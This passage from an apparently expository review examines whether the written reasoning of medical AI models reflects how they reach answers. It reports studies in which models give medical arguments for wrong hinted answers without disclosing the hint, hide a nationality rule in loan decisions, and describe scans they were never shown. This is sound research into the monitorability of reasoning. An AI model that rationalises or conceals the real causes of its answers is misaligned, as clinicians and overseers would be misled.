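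Under GRPO, the format reward affects training only when some responses in a group follow the format and others don't. If all four responses to the chest-pain question use the tags and earn an extra point, the rewards become 2, 2, 1 and 1. The average also rises by one, so the advantages are still +1, +1, −1 and −1. The format reward also doesn't reward useful content between the tags. Pan and colleagues found a trace that contained no analysis but received the full reward.

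### When the model needs the written steps

There is a good argument that rewarding correct answers should sometimes make the trace matter more. Large language models use the transformer architecture, in which information about each token passes through a fixed series of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can get back to an earlier layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. As *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains, a calculation with too many consecutive steps for one pass must therefore go through the text. On such problems, a model can't reliably earn the reward unless its trace carries part of the computation. In the algebra above, traces that do so have a high chance of leading to a correct answer, while the rest do little better than guessing, so training should favour traces that carry part of the computation.

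The condition is that the model cannot get the answer without the written steps, whether in a single pass, by guessing or through a shortcut. Researchers can check this by making the model answer without writing the steps first.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether rewarding a model's answers makes its written reasoning matter to the answer. They trained a small open model on 40 kinds of puzzle. To measure the causal importance of a reasoning trace, they cut it off at successive points and recorded how much the probability of the final answer changed. They also measured sufficiency, or whether a second model reaches the same answer from the trace alone as from the trace and the question together. During training, causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose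 reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model again to answer without reasoning. This version did about five points better on average than the one trained to reason on tasks where the traces had ended up low on both measures, but 18 points worse on tasks where they were high on either. This fits the argument from necessity and shows how often its condition fails, at least for small models on puzzles.

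Recall-type exam questions probably fail it too, though questions with real arithmetic, such as a dose adjusted for weight and kidney function, are more likely to pass. A question about which organism usually causes a disease needs a stored fact. A longer case may need two or three links, from findings to diagnosis to drug, which is still not much computation. The medical results are consistent with this, since Med3D-R1 lost little accuracy without an instruction to reason and Med-R1 did better when trained without reasoning. *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* describes its own tests, which use general exam questions, as a setting where written reasoning isn't necessary. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* adds that models sometimes keep writing after they have internally reached an answer, depending on the question's difficulty.

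Other medical tasks do meet the condition, but that does not guarantee disclosure. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, call a trace necessary if the model would give the answer less than 1 percent of the time without it. Four-option questions rarely meet this standard, because a random guess is right a quarter of the time. General exam questions with a planted hint did not meet it, because the model could give the hinted answer without a trace. But the trace was necessary in many cases of a harder task, which was to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient.

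Bürger and colleagues removed one fact at a time from these cases and sampled the model's diagnosis many times. If a model is correct in 50 percent of runs with a fact and 40 percent without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depend on that fact. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct responses with a necessary trace, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24 percent. These two facts almost never appeared as reasons in the traces.

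Most of the influence of the patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seems to have worked through the trace, without the trace ever stating it. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model used these facts only at the end. They took traces written without the fact and inserted it at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This reproduced about 7 percent of the effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry. A trace can therefore be indispensable and still leave out an important cause. Bürger and colleagues expect an influence to become visible only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process that influence in particular, but they haven't tested this.

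### Vestigial reasoning

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a blog post from April 2025, offers a hypothesis for why a model may keep writing reasoning steps even if it doesn't need them. Early in training, some responses earn a reward partly by luck, and the algorithm reinforces all of their text. Later the model learns to get the answer directly from the input. The written steps then make no difference to the reward, so nothing removes them. The post's author is fairly confident of the general picture but thinks parts of it could be significantly wrong.

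The main example is *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Arditi and colleagues used GRPO to train a chat model to approve or reject loan applications, rewarding it for the right decision and format. The hidden rule was to approve Canadians and reject Americans. The trained model followed the rule in 99.5 percent of new cases but never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it treated a shortfall of $1,090 as a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

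Arditi then had the model decide without reasoning. It still followed the rule in 73.6 percent of cases, or 81.3 percent when the instructions no longer asked for an analysis. According to the post, the reasoning was mostly vestigial and the drop came from the unfamiliar format. But a model that ignored nationality would match the rule about half the time. Relative to that baseline, removing the reasoning took away between a third and a half of what the model had learned, which is a large loss if the reasoning was mostly vestigial.

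Another of the original tests is harder to reconcile with the idea that the trace had no effect. Arditi and colleagues kept the trace fixed and switched the nationality in the application, and about 85 percent of the decisions stayed the same. So when a trace was present, the model mostly took its decision from that text. Nationality influenced how favourable the analysis sounded, and the analysis then determined the decision. One reader suggested that the model had already decided and used the trace as a convenient record of its decision. On either reading, the trace affected the outcome but was unfaithful, because it concealed the rule. The loan experiment therefore supports the claim that the model could often do without its trace, which is weaker than the hypothesis.

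Another reader objected that a penalty on length would probably eliminate useless text. The post's author agreed, but added that the loan model might then write no reasoning at all. Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with the hypothesis but don't confirm it, because many of their idle traces had little influence even before training. Text is vestigial only if it was once useful, or at least correlated with reward, and later stopped mattering. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the ablation at several points during training.

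## Tests that alter the question or add a hint: medical exam questions

Anyone who can send questions to a model can test its explanations without access to its weights or training. In an ablation, researchers remove from the question something that the explanation cites, to find stated reasons that did not affect the answer. In a hint test, they add a cue, usually one that points to a wrong answer, to find out whether it changes the answer without being mentioned in the explanation.

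Both designs predate the medical studies. Young (2026) recounts in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* that Turpin and colleagues put biasing features into prompts in 2023 and found that models rarely mentioned these features, even when the features changed the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered the reasoning instead of the question, by cutting traces short or inserting a mistake. The reasoning changed their model's answer more than 60 percent of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school science questions. Results from mathematics therefore can't be assumed to apply to medicine.

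### Removing a cited finding

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) ran an ablation and two kinds of hint test on three commercial models from 2025, and surveyed physicians and laypeople. It used 100 questions from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In the ablation, each model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, and supported each step with an exact quote from the question. The researchers then replaced one quote at a time with the word REDACTED and asked again.

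Removing a cited finding changed the answer about one time in ten (10 percent for ChatGPT-5, 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 for Claude Opus 4.1). Afolabi and colleagues read this as a sign of post-hoc rationalisation. Their figures contradict their further claim that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them. For ChatGPT-5, 31 percent of removals from questions it had got wrong produced the right answer, while 5 percent of removals from questions it had got right produced a wrong one. But it had got 92 questions right and only 8 wrong, so per 100 questions an average removal lost four or five right answers and gained two or three. The other two models had a net loss of between five and eight. Removals therefore did more harm than good in all three models, which suggests that the models were using some of the findings they cited.

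Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. Each model listed up to five key clinical concepts along with its answer. The researchers deleted one concept at a time from the question and report that 23.3 percent of these deletions changed the answer. In a separate test, they had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times while keeping its content. The table compares the two results.

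| Model | Accuracy | Answer changed after removing a cited concept | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87% | 23% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 82% | 33% | 14% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 28% | 30% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 28% | 51% |

MedGemma, which Google tuned for medicine, was the most accurate of the six models, but the concepts it cited affected its answers about as often as the average model's did. The models also differ in size, design and general training, so these results can't isolate the effect of medical tuning. That would require running the same test on Gemma 3, the general model that Google adapted.

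For three of the six models, rewording a question (last column) changed the answer at least as often as removing a cited concept did. Some of the rewordings may have lost a detail, but much of the apparent causal influence in the ablation test could be ordinary instability in the models' answers. Removing a concept had a clearer effect on MedGemma, GPT-4o-mini and the DeepSeek model, changing the answer 9 to 19 points more often than rewording did.

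Bolla and colleagues' worked example raises another doubt. A newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini identifies possible DiGeorge syndrome and so picks low parathyroid hormone as the likely test result. Its list of key concepts includes "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism". Both count as causal because the answer changed after their removal, but neither appears in the case as quoted. Hypoparathyroidism is also just another name for the chosen answer, so deleting it would remove the answer rather than a reason for it.

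### When several findings each suffice

Even a perfectly executed ablation can give a faithful explanation a low score, because a case often contains more evidence than the diagnosis needs. One question that Afolabi and colleagues used describes a 6-month-old boy with recurrent bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair. A blood smear shows microbes inside large vacuoles in his neutrophils, a type of white blood cell. The right answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, an inherited immune disorder, and the model cited all three findings.

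One ablation replaced "recurrent bacterial infections" with the word REDACTED. The next sentence of the question still mentioned that the boy had been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections, so the edit removed almost no information. Even with every mention of the infections deleted, the hair or the smear alone would point to Chediak-Higashi among the five options, so a good doctor wouldn't change the diagnosis either.

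Suppose one model relies on both the silver hair and the smear, while another ignores them and has memorised the answer to a question that opens with a 6-month-old boy. Removing either finding alone changes neither model's answer, so both models score zero on these findings, although only the second is rationalising. Removing both findings together would distinguish the models, because only the first would lose its grounds for the diagnosis. Afolabi and colleagues name such joint removals as future work. Bolla and colleagues do too, and they acknowledge that their deletions may leave redundant cues in place.

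Redundancy could also explain the most striking result in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. When the model's answer was right, 21.2 percent of the cited concepts changed it when removed, compared with 39.8 percent when the answer was wrong. Bolla and colleagues suggest that many right answers come from shortcuts that the model rationalises afterwards. A similar gap could appear if a model adds up the evidence for each option and picks the highest total. On an easy question, the right diagnosis might have 8 points and its nearest rival 3. Removing a finding worth 3 points leaves 5, so the answer stands. On a hard question, the leading option might have 5 points and its rival 4, so removing the same finding changes the answer. The model gives the finding the same weight both times, but the test gives a lower score on the easy question, which the model is also more likely to get right.

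Two other results fit this account. Removals changed the answer more often on harder questions, and less often when the model gave the same answer on repeated runs. Reliance on shortcuts would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these data which explanation is right.

A complementary test keeps only the cited text and deletes everything else. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the standard measure, which researchers call sufficiency:

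$$\mathrm{SUFF} = s(x) - s(x^R)$$

Here $s(x)$ is the score the model gives its original answer when it reads the whole question $x$, and $s(x^R)$ is the score for the same answer when it reads only the cited text. A value near zero means the cited text is enough to support the answer. The silver hair would probably pass this test, but that wouldn't prove the model used the hair when it read the full case, because it might have relied on the smear instead.

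Both medical studies removed text only from the question, not from the reasoning trace. They therefore tested whether the cited evidence affected the answer, but not whether the written reasoning did. For example, a model could decide on Chediak-Higashi from the smear before writing anything, then write a trace that correctly cites the smear as the reason but has no effect on the answer.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, removed sentences from the reasoning one at a time instead of changing the question. On MedQA, this changed the answer less than 2 percent of the time for Claude Opus 4.6, 24 percent for o4-mini and 48 percent for Grok 4 in its reasoning mode. On the five non-medical tasks, it changed o4-mini's answer between 74 and 88 percent of the time. Models from DeepSeek's R1 series also depended heavily on their written steps in mathematics.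 Basu and Chakraborty attribute this dependence to reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

This is evidence that reinforcement learning can make a trace matter more to the answer, but it is weak evidence about medicine, where o4-mini had by far its lowest result. Basu and Chakraborty compared different models, not one model before and after training. Grok 4's developer has not disclosed its training method, so they classed its reasoning mode as lacking this kind of training based on its behavior, which makes the argument partly circular. Because OpenAI hides o4-mini's raw reasoning, the sentences they removed must have come from its visible reply.

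Basu and Chakraborty try to rule out redundancy with a mathematical bound, but they read the inequality backwards. They reason that if a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, removing one step can change the answer at most $1/k$ of the time. On a task about the tone of film reviews, removals changed GPT-5.4's answer 0.1 percent of the time, and they infer that redundancy would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. The bound actually implies that $k$ is at most 1,000, and it could be as low as two. If two routes each suffice, as with the hair and the smear, no single removal will ever change the answer.

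### Removing the right answer

A multiple-choice exam gives a model a short list containing the correct answer, which no patient does. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed this help by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 of them.

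All six models did worse on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1 dropped from 93 to 84 percent and o3-mini from 96 to 79 percent. The other four, which Bedi and colleagues class as standard rather than reasoning models, lost between 26 and 38 points. Llama 3.3 70B dropped the most, from 81 to 43 percent.

The altered questions test the same medicine as the originals but are harder. A model that is unsure can pick the best-fitting option in the original version, but in the altered version it must be confident enough to reject every diagnosis or treatment on the list. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both, but the added difficulty could lower its score too. Human candidates might also lose marks, and the study has no human comparison. The result does show that accuracy on the standard questions overstates what these models can do when the right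 answer is not listed. It does not show whether their reasoning is faithful, because Bedi and colleagues scored the answers but not the explanations.

The smaller losses of the two reasoning models suggest that reinforcement learning can at least make answers more robust, but the six models differ in too many other ways to isolate its effect. The estimates are also rough because there were 68 questions, and the 95 percent interval for DeepSeek-R1's loss runs from about 3 to 19 points.

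### Following a wrong hint

Redundancy is less of a problem for hint tests. If a model switches to the hinted answer and would not have chosen it otherwise, the hint must have had some influence. The test then only has to check whether the explanation mentions the hint.

Afolabi and colleagues added to each of their 100 questions a line stating that a particular option was correct. When the line named the right option, accuracy rose to 99 or 100 percent. The table shows the results when the line named a wrong option.

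| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Answers that matched the wrong hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude mentioned the hint only when the hint was wrong. It chose the hinted option 80 percent of the time whether or not its explanation mentioned the hint. A doctor who read the explanation would at least have been warned about the hint in half of the cases. The other two models' explanations gave medical arguments for wrong answers without mentioning the hint that had prompted them.

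There are three reasons to be careful about these numbers. The hint was a plain instruction from the user, and Afolabi and colleagues accept that models trained to follow instructions may well comply with it. They also limited explanations to two to four sentences, which leaves little room to discuss where an answer came from. Finally, they analysed the short explanation in the model's reply rather than a full reasoning trace.

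A subtler cue had almost no effect. Each prompt began with three solved examples whose correct answer was always option B, followed by a question whose correct answer was not B. The models chose B no more than 2 percent of the time. None of the explanations mentioned the pattern, but we can't judge their faithfulness from this because the pattern hardly influenced the answers. Afolabi and colleagues contrast this result with the earlier findings of Turpin and colleagues, and suggest that newer models may be more robust or that MedQA questions may be too easy for the cue to matter.

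*MedOmni-45°* (Ji, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a wider range of hints on a much larger scale. Its benchmark has 1,804 medical questions, including 500 from an existing public set. It uses seven types of hint, including an appeal to clinical guidelines, a suggestion from the user, a highlighted option and a reference to the model's own earlier response. Each type has two versions that favour different options. Testing seven models produced about 189,000 responses.

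Ji and colleagues measured how often a hint made a model switch to the option it favoured, and whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint when that happened. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, acknowledged hints up to 84 percent of the time, depending on the type of hint. GPT-4o did so only 20 to 30 percent of the time. Accuracy varied little, from 78 percent for QwQ-32B to 83 percent for GPT-4o, so models with similar accuracy on a medical benchmark can differ greatly in how often they acknowledge hints.

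Ji and colleagues' published formula for faithfulness doesn't fit these results. It divides the number of acknowledged switches by the number of hinted questions, so a model that rarely switched could never get a high score. But QwQ-32B scored well on both faithfulness and resistance to hints, so the reported figures are presumably shares of the switched answers alone. If so, some of them rest on few cases. For example, acknowledgement averaged below 10 percent for hints that referred to the model's earlier response, but these hints rarely changed an answer.

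The benchmark includes one medically tuned reasoning model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B. It was almost as accurate as GPT-4o, but Ji and colleagues describe its combined score for disclosure and resistance to hints as unexpectedly low. They conclude that medical training alone does not make a model safe in this respect. The result shows that an accurate model can still have a low combined score, but we can't tell whether medical training made disclosure better or worse without testing the same model before that training.

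### What counts as mentioning a hint

A hint test also needs a way to decide whether an explanation acknowledges the hint, and the choice of method can change the result considerably. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 reasoning traces, in which open models had switched to a wrong hinted answer on general exam and science questions. A search for set phrases found acknowledgement in 74.4 percent of the traces. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the rest raised the figure to 82.6 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, judging alone, found acknowledgement in 69.7 percent.

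The gap was widest when the hint was someone's opinion about the answer. The panel method counted 97 percent of these traces as acknowledging the hint, and Claude counted 54 percent. Young explains that the methods measure different things. A trace may mention that a professor favours option C and then justify C on other grounds. A phrase search counts this as acknowledgement, but a judge that checks whether the trace gives the professor's view as a reason for the answer may not. The method also changed the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgement.

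Afolabi and colleagues also used a phrase search, which could miss real acknowledgements of the hint. To avoid counting explanations that rejected the hint, they excluded any in which a word such as "although" or "despite" came before "hint". This rule would also exclude a clear admission such as "Although the smear suggests A, I followed the hint". They checked a sample by hand, found no errors and describe their rates as lower bounds. The true rates for ChatGPT-5 and Gemini may therefore be above zero, and the 51 percent for Claude could easily be different with another method.

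Using the same detector before and after fine-tuning removes much of this problem, but not all of it. If training makes traces longer, they may mention more of the prompt, and a phrase search would then show better disclosure even if the stated reasons were no closer to the real ones.

Zaman and Srivastava object to the inference from silence to unfaithfulness, whichever detector researchers use. Besides the experiment in which they replaced traces with an ellipsis, they measured how much of a hint's influence passes through a trace that doesn't mention it. Let $x$ be the original question and $c$ the trace that the model writes for it. Let $x_h$ be the question with the hint and $c_h$ the trace that the model then writes. If $p_h$ is the probability of the hinted answer, the hint has two effects:

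$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\big] \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\big[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\big]$$

The direct effect is the change in the answer when the hint is added to the question but the original trace is kept. The indirect effect is the change when the question stays free of the hint but the trace is replaced with one generated with the hint. For three small models on three sets of general questions, a hint attributed to a Stanford professor had a clear indirect effect in every case. The traces did not mention the professor, but part of the hint's effect on the answer still came through them.

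Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each trace many times, reasoning that a model with limited space may leave out a cause in one attempt and include it in another. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one trace mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90 percent for one model but stayed below 50 percent for the other two. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in a visual mark beside the answer, extra attempts barely helped these small models. Detection was also unreliable here. Only 36 percent of the traces that the automated judge marked as mentioning the hint really did, and the judge found only 31 percent of the traces that mentioned it. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the ellipsis test on traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

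These results are a good reason not to assume that a trace has no effect on the answer just because it doesn't mention the hint. They are less reassuring for a doctor who has to rely on the explanation and normally sees one trace, not 16. If a wrong hint affects the answer through a trace that presents only medical arguments, the doctor will look for a medical error and won't know to question the hint. Hint tests can therefore underestimate how much a trace contributes to the answer while correctly showing that it omits a cause the reader needs to know.

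### Changing the reasoning instead of the question

Researchers can test more directly whether a model uses its reasoning by editing that reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes to match. But a model may follow the edited text only because someone supplied it. *Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these two possibilities in two medical models that read images, LLaVA-Med and a small version of MedGemma, mainly using yes-or-no questions about radiology scans.

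Each model first answered a question and gave its reasoning. GPT-4o-mini then changed one clinical detail in that reasoning, such as whether a finding was present or which side of the body it was on, and noted which answer the edited text implied. Bhowal and colleagues counted the model as following its reasoning only if it switched to that implied answer. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changed at all. Replacing a finding with its opposite also reduces the redundancy problem, because it adds evidence against the model's answer instead of only removing one of several reasons for it.

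They supplied the edited text in two ways. In one version, it appeared in the prompt as outside evidence, with an instruction to trust it. In the other, it replaced the model's own reasoning, and the model continued from there to an answer. LLaVA-Med followed the edit in 33.3 percent of cases when it appeared as evidence and 73.5 percent when it replaced the model's reasoning. For MedGemma, the figures were 55.9 and 61.6 percent. Rewording the reasoning without changing its content altered at most about 3 percent of answers, so sensitivity to wording explains little of the effect.

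To measure deference, Bhowal and colleagues removed the instruction to trust the evidence. This made no clear difference to LLaVA-Med, but MedGemma changed its answer 9 percentage points less often, so about a sixth of its apparent use of the evidence was due to the instruction. They then changed only the stated source of the text. MedGemma was slightly more likely to change its answer for a senior radiologist's note (46.1 percent) than for a medical student's (42.5 percent). LLaVA-Med changed its answer about equally often for those two sources, but only 18.4 percent of the time when the text was labelled as its own earlier finding. Labelling text as the model's own evidently has a very different effect from putting it where the model's reasoning would be.

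Bhowal and colleagues conclude that both models use their stated reasoning in most cases, and that tests that present the reasoning as outside evidence underestimate how often they do. The experiment shows that text in the reasoning position can determine the answer, but not that the original reasoning produced the original answer, because the image may have determined the answer before the model wrote anything. The reasoning was also short, averaging 11 words for LLaVA-Med and 30 for MedGemma. If the question is whether the heart is enlarged and the reasoning is that it appears enlarged, reversing that statement nearly reverses the answer, so a model that changes its answer may only be staying consistent with its previous sentence.

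How often the answer followed the edit depended heavily on the type of detail changed. When an edit in the reasoning position changed whether a finding was present, LLaVA-Med's answer followed it 86 percent of the time and MedGemma's 74 percent. When the edit swapped left and right, the rates were 17 and 47 percent. These lower rates come from only 29 and 38 questions, but confusing left and right can lead surgeons to operate on the wrong side of the body.

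## Medical image models before and after reinforcement learning

In medicine, researchers have come closest to testing a model's reasoning before and after training in work on models that read scans and microscope slides. A simple intervention on these models is to swap the image and keep the question the same. If a shadow on an X-ray really led a model to diagnose pneumonia, the model should give a different answer when shown an X-ray without the shadow.

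### The right question with the wrong image

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba that takes images and text. One was the original, and the other two came from *MedVLThinker* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which trained the original with GRPO. One of these was trained on text-only exam questions and the other on PMC-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures from medical papers. The reward was +1 for a correct answer in the required format and −1 for anything else, regardless of whether the model used the image.

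Zafar and colleagues drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PMC-VQA, PathVQA (microscope slides), and SLAKE and VQA-RAD (both mainly radiology). Each model answered every question with the right image, with a plain grey one, and with an image picked at random from the same benchmark. They then compared the answers $a$ and the accuracy $\mathrm{Acc}$ with the right and the wrong image:

$$\text{accuracy lost} = \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{right}} - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{wrong}} \qquad \text{answers changed} = P(a_{\text{right}} \neq a_{\text{wrong}})$$

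$$\text{claims with an unchanged answer} = P(\text{visual claim and } a_{\text{right}} = a_{\text{wrong}})$$

The three measures are the visual reliance score, image sensitivity and the hallucinated visual reasoning rate. A visual claim is a statement in the reasoning that uses words such as "visible" or "irregular" and adds something the question did not mention. The table gives the results for PMC-VQA.

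| Version | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, grey image | Accuracy, wrong image | Accuracy lost | Answers changed | Claims with an unchanged answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 29% | 25% | 25 points | 63% | 24% |
| Trained on text | 44% | 30% | 25% | 19 points | 65% | 27% |
| Trained on images | 57% | 48% | 44% | 13 points | 55% | 31% |

With the wrong image, the original model's accuracy fell to 25 percent, the rate expected from guessing on four-option questions. Training on images raised accuracy by 7 points with the right image, but by 19 points with either the wrong image or the grey one. The model had evidently learned to answer many of these questions from their text. One possible reason is that GPT-3.5 wrote the questions, and a language model that writes one true option and three false ones may leave patterns in the wording.

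The image-trained version made a visual claim in 64 of its 100 responses, and in 31 of those 64 (48 percent) it gave the same answer when given the wrong image. The share was lower for the original model, at 24 of 60 (40 percent).

### How far the pattern holds

Across all four benchmarks, the image-trained version scored 58.8 percent, compared with 56.5 percent for the original, and changed its answer in 39.8 percent of cases, compared with 48.2 percent. The text-trained version was no more accurate overall than the original (56.2 percent) and changed its answer slightly more often (50.0 percent).

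The fall in changed answers is probably real. The rate fell on all four benchmarks, and the 95 percent interval for the drop is about 2 to 15 points if we treat the two versions' results as independent. The rise in wrong-image accuracy on PMC-VQA is also unlikely to be due to chance. The overall gain in accuracy is much less certain, because the interval for such a difference extends about 7 points either way.

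The PathVQA test used only 100 questions, too few to settle whether the models rely on the image. The original model scored 62 percent with the right slide and 62 percent with the wrong one. The text-trained version scored 56 percent with the right slide and 65 percent with the wrong one, which Zafar and colleagues present as negative reliance on the image. But the interval for its accuracy loss with the wrong slide runs from −21 to +5 points, and the intervals for the other two versions also include zero. The lack of a significant loss is weak evidence of text shortcuts, because the original model's interval allows a loss of up to 13 points, though Zafar and colleagues count it as strong evidence.

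The accuracy gains outside PMC-VQA also look doubtful when compared with results on the full benchmarks. On a 100-question sample from VQA-RAD, accuracy rose from 54 to 63 percent in both trained versions. Huang and colleagues tested the same models on all of VQA-RAD and found that accuracy fell from 68.8 percent to 64.7 percent in the text-trained version and 63.5 percent in the image-trained one. Sampling alone can't explain the gap between the original model's scores of 54 and 68.8 percent, so the two teams probably also used different prompts or extracted answers differently.

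On the full versions of all four benchmarks, the image-trained model averaged 60.6 percent, slightly below the original model's 62.3. The image-trained model gained 6 points on PMC-VQA, whose questions it had trained on, and lost 8 on PathVQA. The finding that reinforcement learning raised accuracy while weakening the use of images is therefore well supported only for PMC-VQA.

### When two measures of image use disagree

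On VQA-RAD, the image-trained version lost more accuracy than the original when given the wrong image (17 points against 9), which suggests that it relied on the image more. But it changed its answer less often (29 percent against 43), which suggests the opposite. The text is identical with either image, so only the image can cause the loss of accuracy. Zafar and colleagues' explanation, that the model had learned better text shortcuts, therefore can't be right.

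Some algebra gives a better explanation. Let $h$ be the share of questions that a model gets right with the right image and wrong with the wrong one, and let $g$ be the share where the reverse happens. If every question has two possible answers, as yes-or-no questions do, each change of answer belongs to one of these groups:

$$\text{accuracy lost} = h - g \qquad \text{answers changed} = h + g$$

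This gives $h = 0.26$ and $g = 0.17$ for the original model, and $h = 0.23$ and $g = 0.06$ for the image-trained version. The cases where the right image helped hardly changed, while the cases where the wrong image did better fell by about two-thirds. On this benchmark, the model's answers may simply have become more stable. A model that switches easily between yes and no will change many answers after any change to its input, and making it more stable reduces the number of changed answers without making it any less able to use a scan.

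Another weakness of a random swap is that the correct answer may be the same for the replacement image as for the original. If the question is "Is the liver normal?" and both scans show a normal liver, a model that reads them perfectly will say yes both times. If the correct answer stays the same for half of the swaps, a perfect model would change only half of its answers. So the test can't support Zafar and colleagues' claim that 60.2 percent of the image-trained version's answers "ignore image content entirely".

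A study of chest X-rays, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), has a design that deals with both problems. The researchers swap each X-ray once for one with the opposite label and once for one with the same label, then subtract:

$$\text{use of the image} = F_{\text{opposite}} - F_{\text{same}}$$

Each $F$ is the share of initially correct answers that change after the swap. A model that changes 60 percent of those answers when the label changes and 10 percent when it doesn't scores 50 points. A model that changes 30 percent in both cases scores zero, as does one that never changes an answer. Nobody has reported this measure for the MedVLThinker models before and after training.

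*From Reward Signal to Visual Utility* (2026) tests models on 2,000 questions, each asked with the correct image, no image and a shuffled image, and records which of the three answers are right. In one example, a question about an abdominal CT scan, the model was right without the scan and with the wrong scan, but wrong with the correct one. After GRPO, it was right in all three conditions. On a benchmark, this would count as an improvement in reading scans, although the model had already given the right answer without one.

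### Descriptions that do not come from the image

Suppose a model writes "there is consolidation in the left lower lobe" and diagnoses pneumonia, then gives the same diagnosis when researchers substitute a clear X-ray. It may have described the clear lungs correctly, which would mean the diagnosis did not depend on the description, or it may have reported consolidation again, which would mean the description did not depend on the image. In both cases, the explanation misstates how the scan led to the diagnosis.

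Zafar and colleagues compared only the models' answers, so their averages don't show which link failed. They do show one case in which a model had to say whether a liver was normal, first from an abdominal CT scan and then from a chest X-ray. With the X-ray, the text-trained version wrote that such an image does not show the liver in detail, but then described a liver of normal size and shape and called it normal. The image-trained version also noted the problem but declined to give a verdict. That response was better, yet it came from the version with the lowest image sensitivity overall, so a single well-chosen trace can easily give the wrong impression of a model.

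Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Mirage* that models can describe images they were never given. When the researchers asked leading commercial models about images without attaching them, the models confidently described visual details more than 60 percent of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on a missing chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a stroke from a missing brain scan.

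Without images, four of these models kept 70 to 80 percent of their usual accuracy on six benchmarks. Lucky guesses inflate that figure somewhat. On yes-or-no questions, a model that normally scores 75 percent would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

Asadi and colleagues then fine-tuned a small text-only model on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On held-out questions, it outscored the commercial models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. It also wrote visual explanations that were, in their judgement, sometimes indistinguishable from the reference explanations. This shows that a model can score well and describe an X-ray convincingly without access to the image. Because the fine-tuning was supervised, the result is not evidence about the effects of reinforcement learning.

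The link from description to answer may be stronger. Bhowal and colleagues found that two models usually changed their answers to match edits to their written reasoning. In a partial repeat of the test with a grey rectangle in place of the scan, both models followed the edited text more often, which suggests that the real scan had kept some answers from changing. If a model writes its description from the wording of the question and then answers from that description, its reasoning affects the answer but gives a doctor no information about the patient's scan.

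Training can also weaken the link between a model's reasoning and its answer. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train the same Qwen model on counting and spatial questions about everyday images. Another language model judged whether each trace's conclusion matched the final answer. As training went on, accuracy rose and agreement between reasoning and answer generally fell. They warn that results varied widely between repeat runs, sometimes more than between training datasets. They also point out that agreement is a weaker property than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it. A trace that matches the answer may still be a rationalisation, although one that contradicts the answer clearly doesn't explain it.

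### Rewarding a model for using the image

If a reward for correct answers doesn't make a model look at the image, an obvious remedy is to reward looking. In July 2026, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* They trained the original Qwen model with GRPO and this reward:

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}] + 0.5 \times \mathbf{1}[\text{answer changes when the image changes}]$$

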